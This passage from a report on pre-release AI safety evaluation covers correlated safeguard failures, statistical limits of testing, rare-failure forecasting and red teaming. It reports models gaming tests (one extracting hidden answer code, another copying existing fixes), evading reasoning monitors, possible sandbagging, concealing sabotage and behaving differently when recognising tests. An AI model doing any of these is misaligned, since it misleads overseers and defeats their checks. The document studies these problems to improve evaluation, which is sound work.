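A fourth layer adds almost no protection here, because the common cause defeats it too. Making the layers less alike helps far more. Layering is still worthwhile, since even with the common cause, three layers let through 1.07% of attacks, compared with 10% for one layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also recommends using several protections rather than searching for one extremely dependable technique, arguing that no single technique guarantees enough safety.

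Layers built on similar models are likely to share causes of failure. Developers train models on overlapping text with similar methods, and may derive the assistant, the filter and the monitor from the same base model, so the same disguise may work on all three. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews evidence from programming. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models and found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Other work in the review found that models' errors become more correlated as their capability increases.

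Programming errors differ from missed attacks, so these results don't give a value of *β* for safeguards. If anything, an attacker makes the layers more likely to fail together by searching for weaknesses they share.

The problem also affects the evidence developers gather before release. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's model reports, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

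Quite different models can also share a cause of failure. Two monitors that read a model's written reasoning will both miss a plan that the model leaves out of it. A flaw in a shared component such as Brotli could weaken several barriers at once. An approver should ask what software, data and staff each layer depends on, and whether anyone has run the same attacks against all the layers together. Multiplying failure rates from separate tests assumes that the layers fail independently, which the developer needs to show.

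### The training record

No accepted theory predicts a language model's behaviour from its weights or its training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Analysis of the model itself therefore yields assumptions that still need testing, much as the nuclear rule accepts analysis only together with partial test data.

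Some researchers try to predict loss of control from models' behaviour instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on several factors, multiplies the scores, and compares the result with what the models did in simulated long tasks. The correlation was 0.57. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the score accounts for about a third of the variation between cases. The score may help in deciding where to look, but it is far from enough to justify approval, and the outcomes it predicts were simulated.

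The training record is still worth reading, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the model passed a coding task by altering the tests, and the automated grader gave it full marks, training made it more likely to do that again. An approver who finds many such cases has good reason to expect cheating in use and to ask for tests for it.

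Engineering analysis depends on a sufficiently complete record. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend manually reviewing training data, penalizing exploitation of the test environment, and storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can later alter them. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model might learn to write it without changing what it does, which would make monitors that depend on the reasoning less reliable.

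Anthropic also treats the training process as evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Mythos Preview model covers the training environments, the monitoring of training data, and attempts to defeat that monitoring. It also considers "Goodharting", where a measure loses its value because someone has optimised for it. A model trained to do well on one honesty test may pass it without being more honest elsewhere, so the approver needs to know whether the tests in the safety case also shaped the training.

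A clean record is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because reviewers can miss things in very large datasets and a model may generalise from harmless examples in ways that nobody foresaw. In another risk argument, from early 2026, Anthropic puts experience with earlier models and training incentives under "prior expectations", which seems the right place for the incentives. It makes a separate claim about what its assessment of the model found.

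### Inspecting the model's internals

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model while it works. Anthropic experimented with three techniques for doing this in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Sparse autoencoders break the model's internal activity into "features", many of which people can match to a recognisable concept. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the output. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

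Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had about as low a rate of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. It found increases in some areas, including the ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to overstep when operating a computer, but judged that none affected the deployment assessment. The assessment used behavioural tests as well as inspection of the model's internals, so Anthropic did not approve the model on the basis of its internals alone.

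These methods may reveal what is missing from a model's written reasoning. According to *Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, internal representations of rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this.

A feature that researchers label "concealment" may be active because the model is hiding something, or because it is reading about someone else who is. The label is a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

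Anthropic used this approach on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its researchers suppressed the internal representations they associated with this recognition, then ran behavioural audits and deception tests. If a model behaves worse under suppression, its good results probably depended partly on recognising the test, although suppression may also have damaged something else. If its behaviour stays the same, this is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers suppressed the right representations.

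## How much a limited number of tests can show

The hospital has to run its summariser on a sample of notes and count how often it leaves out an allergy, because engineering analysis cannot establish that rate. A small sample can easily miss a rare failure, so the true rate may be above zero even if the hospital finds no omissions.

### The upper bound after a clean run

Suppose the summariser fails on each note with probability *p*, and the hospital tests *n* notes. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

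> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen tests, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

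If some tests fail, the calculation uses the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two to about 6.3/*n*. Turned around, the same formula gives the number of tests that would support a given rate:

| Rate to support | Tests, if none fail | Tests, if one fails | Tests, if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
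| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The hospital wants its tests to support an omission rate of no more than 1 in 2,000, so it needs about 6,000 tests without an omission. A summariser that omits an allergy in 1 of 10,000 summaries, five times better than required, still has a 45% chance of at least one omission in 6,000 tests. If there is exactly one, the hospital could extend the run to 9,500 tests and pass the summariser if no more occur. But this second chance raises the probability of passing a summariser with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 from 5% to 7.6%. The hospital should therefore fix the rules for extending a run before it sees any results.

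For a public chatbot, the same bound of 3 failures in 10,000 would allow 360,000 failures across 1.2 billion conversations. The true number may be far lower, but 10,000 clean tests can't rule out that many. To lower the bound to one expected failure in those conversations, the developer would need 3.6 billion clean tests. The safety case that Buhl, Sett and their co-authors sketched allows one catastrophe in 10^16 conversations. Running enough clean tests to support that rate would take about 82,000 years at a billion tests a day.

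### What can make the bound wrong

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that testers draw their cases the way real use does, and that someone recognises every failure.

Testers often lose independence by taking many samples from one prompt. Suppose they collect 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and all 10,000 are clean. Treating the answers as independent gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if 1% of the prompts people use trigger the failure every time, a set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every answer will then be clean even though the true rate is more than 30 times the bound. Counting prompts instead of answers is safer and gives a bound of 3%. This may be too cautious if the failure is mostly random, but often it isn't. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that much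 of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a behaviour. A hundred notes generated from one template cause the same problem as a hundred answers to one prompt.

Unrepresentative test cases can be just as misleading. If 2% of the hospital's notes come from a ward that still scans handwritten charts, and the summariser omits allergies from 5% of those notes, that ward alone accounts for one omission per 1,000 summaries across the hospital. That is the hospital's whole allowance, and a test set of typed notes would reveal none of these omissions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

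AI developers have the same difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and are generally recognisable as tests. The paper's method, used at OpenAI, makes the test cases closer to real use by having the new model respond to past user conversations.

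The third assumption fails when markers miss omissions. If they catch 80% of them, the bound after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, and the hospital needs 7,500 tests instead of 6,000. The hospital can estimate the share they catch by planting known omissions among the summaries and counting how many the markers find. No number of tests can bound the rate of a kind of failure that the markers never notice. Marking can also take far longer than running the tests. The summariser might process 6,000 notes overnight, but checking them at five minutes each would take 500 hours.

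### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced this limit long before AI engineers did. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

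*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing it would take to establish a similar level of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

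Even if engineers track how a program improves as they remove its bugs and extend the trend, testing can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extended such a trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

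Systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a failure is over a million years in use but only 1.3 years in testing. The hospital's summariser is a bit like this, since a few nights of computing could cover six months of use. But the developer of a chatbot with a million conversations a day would struggle to run tests much faster than users create new cases.

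The calculation for layered protections also depended on safeguards failing independently, which testing does little to prove. Butler and Finelli imagine a system that compares the outputs of three programs, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, two should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If two really fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

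Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different argument. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing. Under their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, a chatbot that has completed 10,000 conversations without a failure has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of completing the next 1.2 billion without one. Anyone who wants to claim more needs well-founded confidence from another source to combine with the test results. In their example, someone who has 1,000 hours of testing and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure essentially has to believe that figure before testing begins.

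Repairing a fault weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except another long run without failures. A developer that retrains a model to remove a bad behaviour has the same problem, and arguably a worse one, since retraining may also change unrelated behaviour.

One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that doesn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms. The aviation standard they discuss instead set no numerical requirement for software errors and asked for good practice and documentation. They think this falls far short of the assurance needed.

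Driverless cars would need less testing, but still more than is practical. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

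By 2015, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the 3/*n* rule, this record cannot rule out a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is acceptable. A test programme can therefore provide enough evidence about one harm but almost no useful evidence about another, even when both come from the same crashes.

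Kalra and Paddock also mention that the car industry sometimes uses a 50% confidence level for components. At that level the upper bound is 0.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so a developer can support the same bound with less than a quarter of the tests. An approver who sees an upper bound should check its confidence level.

### Testing where failures are likely

A tester who knows roughly where failures occur can learn more from each test. Suppose 1% of the hospital's notes are for patients who take more than ten drugs, and staff suspect that the summariser has most trouble with these notes. A random sample of 10,000 notes would include about 100 of them. The hospital can instead make them half the sample and count each failure among them as one-fiftieth of a failure, because these notes are 50 times more common in the test than in use. If the hospital finds ten omissions in those 5,000 notes, they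 add 1 in 50,000 to the estimated overall failure rate. The random sample would probably have contained no such omissions.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for failure-prone cases and mixes in ordinary ones to keep any single result from getting an extreme weight. The estimate still depends on knowing how common each kind of case is in real use. It can also be badly wrong if the search misses a group of failures altogether.

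In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most severe behaviour, sample variations of them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produces wastefully long output. But they built their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

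Such methods work by causing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that this may be dangerous even during an evaluation if the failures are severe. That is a reason to look for methods that predict severe failures without producing them.

### Forecasting failures that no test produced

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. A test normally yields only a pass or a fail, but a passed test may have been close to failing, and their method uses that information:

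1. They wrote queries meant to draw out a harmful behaviour, and measured the probability that the model's answer to each query would show it. They call this the elicitation probability. It may be one in a million for a query that the model appears to refuse every time.
2. They converted each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which puts very small probabilities on a usable scale.
3. They took the ten highest scores and compared each with *S*, the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of *S* falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises.
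4. They fitted the line log *S* = *aψ* + *b* and extended it to *S* = 1/*n*, the level that about one query in a deployment of *n* queries should exceed. This gives a score of −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which they turned back into a probability.
5. From the extended line they forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen probability, and the chance that at least one of the *n* queries produces the behaviour.

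For example, suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 10^−4. The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third (from 6 to 4). A developer who had not seen a single harmful answer could then forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

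In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions on queries about instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 100,000.

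Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the worst-query forecasts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller check that used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

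The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on attackers who adapt to the model or on users who find new uses for it. They also extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six.

Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the worst-case forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the result was about one-sixtieth of the actual value.

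They identify two conditions for an accurate forecast: the line has to stay straight beyond the test data, and the test set has to include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst results. The second condition is very hard to check. If one prompt in 100 million defeats a model's safeguards, a million test prompts will probably include none, while 10 billion in deployment will include about 100. If results on other prompts reveal little about these rare ones, no method of fitting the line can make up for their absence from the test set.

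The results don't show that the method fails for frontier models, because the models tested were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and producing an offensive first word is very different from helping with a weapon. But the errors were all underestimates of risk. An approver can reasonably hold a model back because of an alarming forecast, and should give a reassuring one much less weight.

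Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They recommend checking such a model with measurements not used in training, since it may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Representative and adversarial tests

The upper bound and the forecast both need representative tests, in which testers sample cases to match real use. In adversarial tests, or red teaming, testers search for whatever is most likely to make the model fail. If a red team gets past the safeguards in 40 of 1,000 attempts, that 4% rate doesn't estimate how often users, or even attackers, will succeed. A more skilled team might have succeeded 400 times. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the attempts were not a random sample.

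Astra's refusal rate, for instance, applies only to the requests in OpenAI's test. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative if both models faced the same requests, but neither rate is an estimate of how often real attackers will succeed.

Representative tests work well for estimating benefits and for checking claims about frequent failures in ordinary use, such as the hospital's claim about allergies. They can also be used to check that a new model is no riskier than the old one in ordinary use, but such comparisons need large samples. If the old model fails once in 1,000 uses and the new one fails twice, the hospital would need roughly 18,500 tests of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

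Tests on a representative sample of conversations show almost nothing about deliberate misuse. If one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. Evaluators need adversarial tests to assess the claim that a model cannot give such help, or that its safeguards will always prevent it. One confirmed success refutes either claim, however many earlier attempts failed.

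A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues note that automated searches can miss a behaviour by looking at the wrong kind of input or by stopping too early. They can also turn up failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them. When a red team finds nothing, the approver needs to know how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had, and whether they could change their approach after each failure. If experienced attackers who know how a filter works fail to get past it in two weeks, that is meaningful evidence that it would resist attackers with similar skill and time. It is much weaker evidence that the filter would resist a state with a hundred such people and a year to work.

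Claims about safeguards usually need both red-team tests and tests on representative samples. A red team can look for ways past a filter on biology questions, but it can't measure how often the filter blocks doctors' legitimate questions. To measure that, the developer needs a representative sample of those questions.

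## Where evaluation results cannot stand in for other evidence

The calculations for clean runs and rare failures assume that each test result means what it appears to mean. If a model performs below its ability during a test, or a grader rejects correct work, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The approver then needs a better test or a different kind of evidence, depending on what went wrong.

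### Tests that bring out too little

A test of ability measures what the testers managed to get the model to do. The result depends on their instructions, the tools they provide, how long they let it work, whether it refuses, and how many attempts it gets. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

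Refusals are the easiest of these obstacles to remove. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one. Testers have a much harder time knowing whether they have found the best instructions and tools, since nobody can list the ones they missed.

A low score can also come from sandbagging, where the model deliberately does worse than it could. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, show how hard it is to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level of biological ability and rose only a little on those for Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements over the previous model, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. In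 thezvi's view, the most likely explanation is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well.

That is possible, but the testers also measured different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. A model that had improved at long tasks with tools, but not at biology, could produce the same pattern of results. Evaluators could investigate by briefly training the model on tasks like those in the disappointing tests. A little training can't teach much biology, so a large jump in the score would suggest that the model already had the ability.

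An approver should suspect weak elicitation if scores were still rising when the testers stopped adding attempts and tools, or if outsiders got much more from the model than its developer did. Better testing helps, but testers can't anticipate every technique that users will invent. A claim that the model lacks an ability therefore also needs engineering analysis of what users will be able to do with the model, including whether they can fine-tune it, and expert judgement on how much more a skilled and patient user could get out of it.

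### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave the way the testers seem to want. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, whether during training, testing or use. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of o3 and later models.

Models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 to avoid covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some of the alignment training also made o3 at least twice as likely to show awareness of being tested. Longterm Wiki,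 an online reference site, reports a rise from 2.3% to 4.5%. If the awareness and covert-action figures come from similar tests, stated awareness was too rare to explain the whole improvement, though unstated awareness could explain more of it.

Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Longterm Wiki reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, though side effects of the suppression may explain some of the increase.

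In December 2026 OpenAI reported a result in the opposite direction. In a study that compared fixed sets of tests for known problems with observations of models in training and real work, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle and the testers want to see whether it can finish.

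OpenAI's account gives no figures for the gap, and the finding concerns one kind of behaviour. Still, it shows that models can behave either better or worse under test, so an approver cannot simply assume every result is too favourable and add a margin. The approver has to find out the direction of the error for the model and behaviour in question.

The clearest sign of evaluation awareness is written reasoning that mentions a test or a grader. The absence of such reasoning proves little, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Testers can also remove clues, such as invented names and implausible files, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This work is continual because, as OpenAI warns, an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

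Here the approver needs evidence from settings that are not tests. OpenAI monitors models during internal work, where the tasks are real. It acknowledges that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and that researchers' work may not resemble customers' work. Replaying past conversations with a new model makes a test harder for the model to recognise, although inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test.

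### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends almost entirely on what it does with such attempts:

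| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

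The limited range of the tasks makes this worse. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, the estimate depends on the few it fails, and scoring those few differently can change the estimate substantially. A horizon of 270 hours is also an extrapolation far beyond a day's work.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable supporting analysis for a model that seems well short of a threshold, but it would be much weaker for a model near one. If the threshold had been a horizon of 40 hours, METR's standard method would have put the model below it, while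 both alternatives would have put it above.

An approver can ask for the result under every defensible way of scoring the test. If the decision changes with the scoring, the test can't settle the decision. Harder tasks would help, as would a record of how the model performs on real projects whose results an engineer has checked. METR also believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

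METR also treated the cheating as evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared five months later, showed very little visible cheating. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, it exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. OpenAI's training may well have reduced cheating. But OpenAI also reported, in passages that thezvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and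 was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. METR argues that conventional evaluations before release cannot distinguish real improvement from better evasion, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Faulty test items

Some tests are wrong. SWE-bench Pro gives a model real programming tasks and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. On its 731 public tasks, frontier models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The company had concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores on the older benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

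OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the replacement benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

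The faults push scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject working code. Others check so little that incomplete code passes. The first kind matters more to an approver who wants to know whether a model is below a dangerous level of ability, because it makes the model look weaker than it is.

The scores alone should have raised suspicion. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes must have been on broken ones. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 passes were on tasks with other faults. The model may have passed some of these by guessing well what the hidden tests required.

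Other successes probably came from finding the answer. Hyrax (2026) reports an audit by Cursor, which makes programming tools, of successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

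Approvers should have experts read a sample of passes as well as failures, without knowing how the test marked them. Where the experts often disagree with the marks, the score needs correcting before anyone uses it. OpenAI recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation. Until those exist, engineers' reviews of the model's actual work are better evidence of its ability than another run of the same test. The audit's own total may also be too low, since OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks and would have missed any faults in the other 445.

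### Studies that take longer than a model generation

Multiple-choice questions about virology take minutes to run, but they are weak evidence of whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best available models, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

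Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial provides very little evidence about whether AI affects completion. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the group without AI, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds about two times in three.

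Other measures suggested that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

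The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Most participants had worked with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Someone deciding whether to approve GPT-6.2 Astra in November would have been relying on results from models at least 15 months old, in a field where a few months can matter.

An approver can still use the trial by asking why people failed and whether the new model removes the cause. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A tester can check in a day whether a newer model gets these right, and if it does, the old result for that task is no longer very reassuring. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Participants also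 had trouble using the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, but people may get better at this without any improvement in the models.

Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case. When a slow study is the best available evidence, the approver also needs quick tests of the old and new models on the same tasks, and experts who can judge which steps still hold beginners back. Shorter trials of single steps could update the result, but they would not show how failures add up over a whole project.

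### Harms that nobody can stage

Some claims can't be tested directly, even in a slow study. It would be unethical to have a model help build a working biological weapon and then measure the harm. Testers use stand-ins, as Sequitur did when it asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. Anyone applying the result to a real weapon has to argue that the simulation predicts real laboratory work and that the harmless organisms are similar enough to dangerous ones. Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason for caution about the first assumption, since models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory.

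Testers also have no answer key for a weapon that nobody has invented. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one attempt to get round this, in which the company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. The model could not have looked up the answers, so the test is relevant to original research. But predicting experimental results is only part of inventing something, and 21 results are too few to measure that ability well.

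Testers also have trouble staging situations that do not yet exist. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, again as thezvi quotes it, describes how a model doing AI research could alter results or introduce flaws that look like ordinary work. The harm might appear only in later models trained with that research, in which case a test that ended earlier would miss it.

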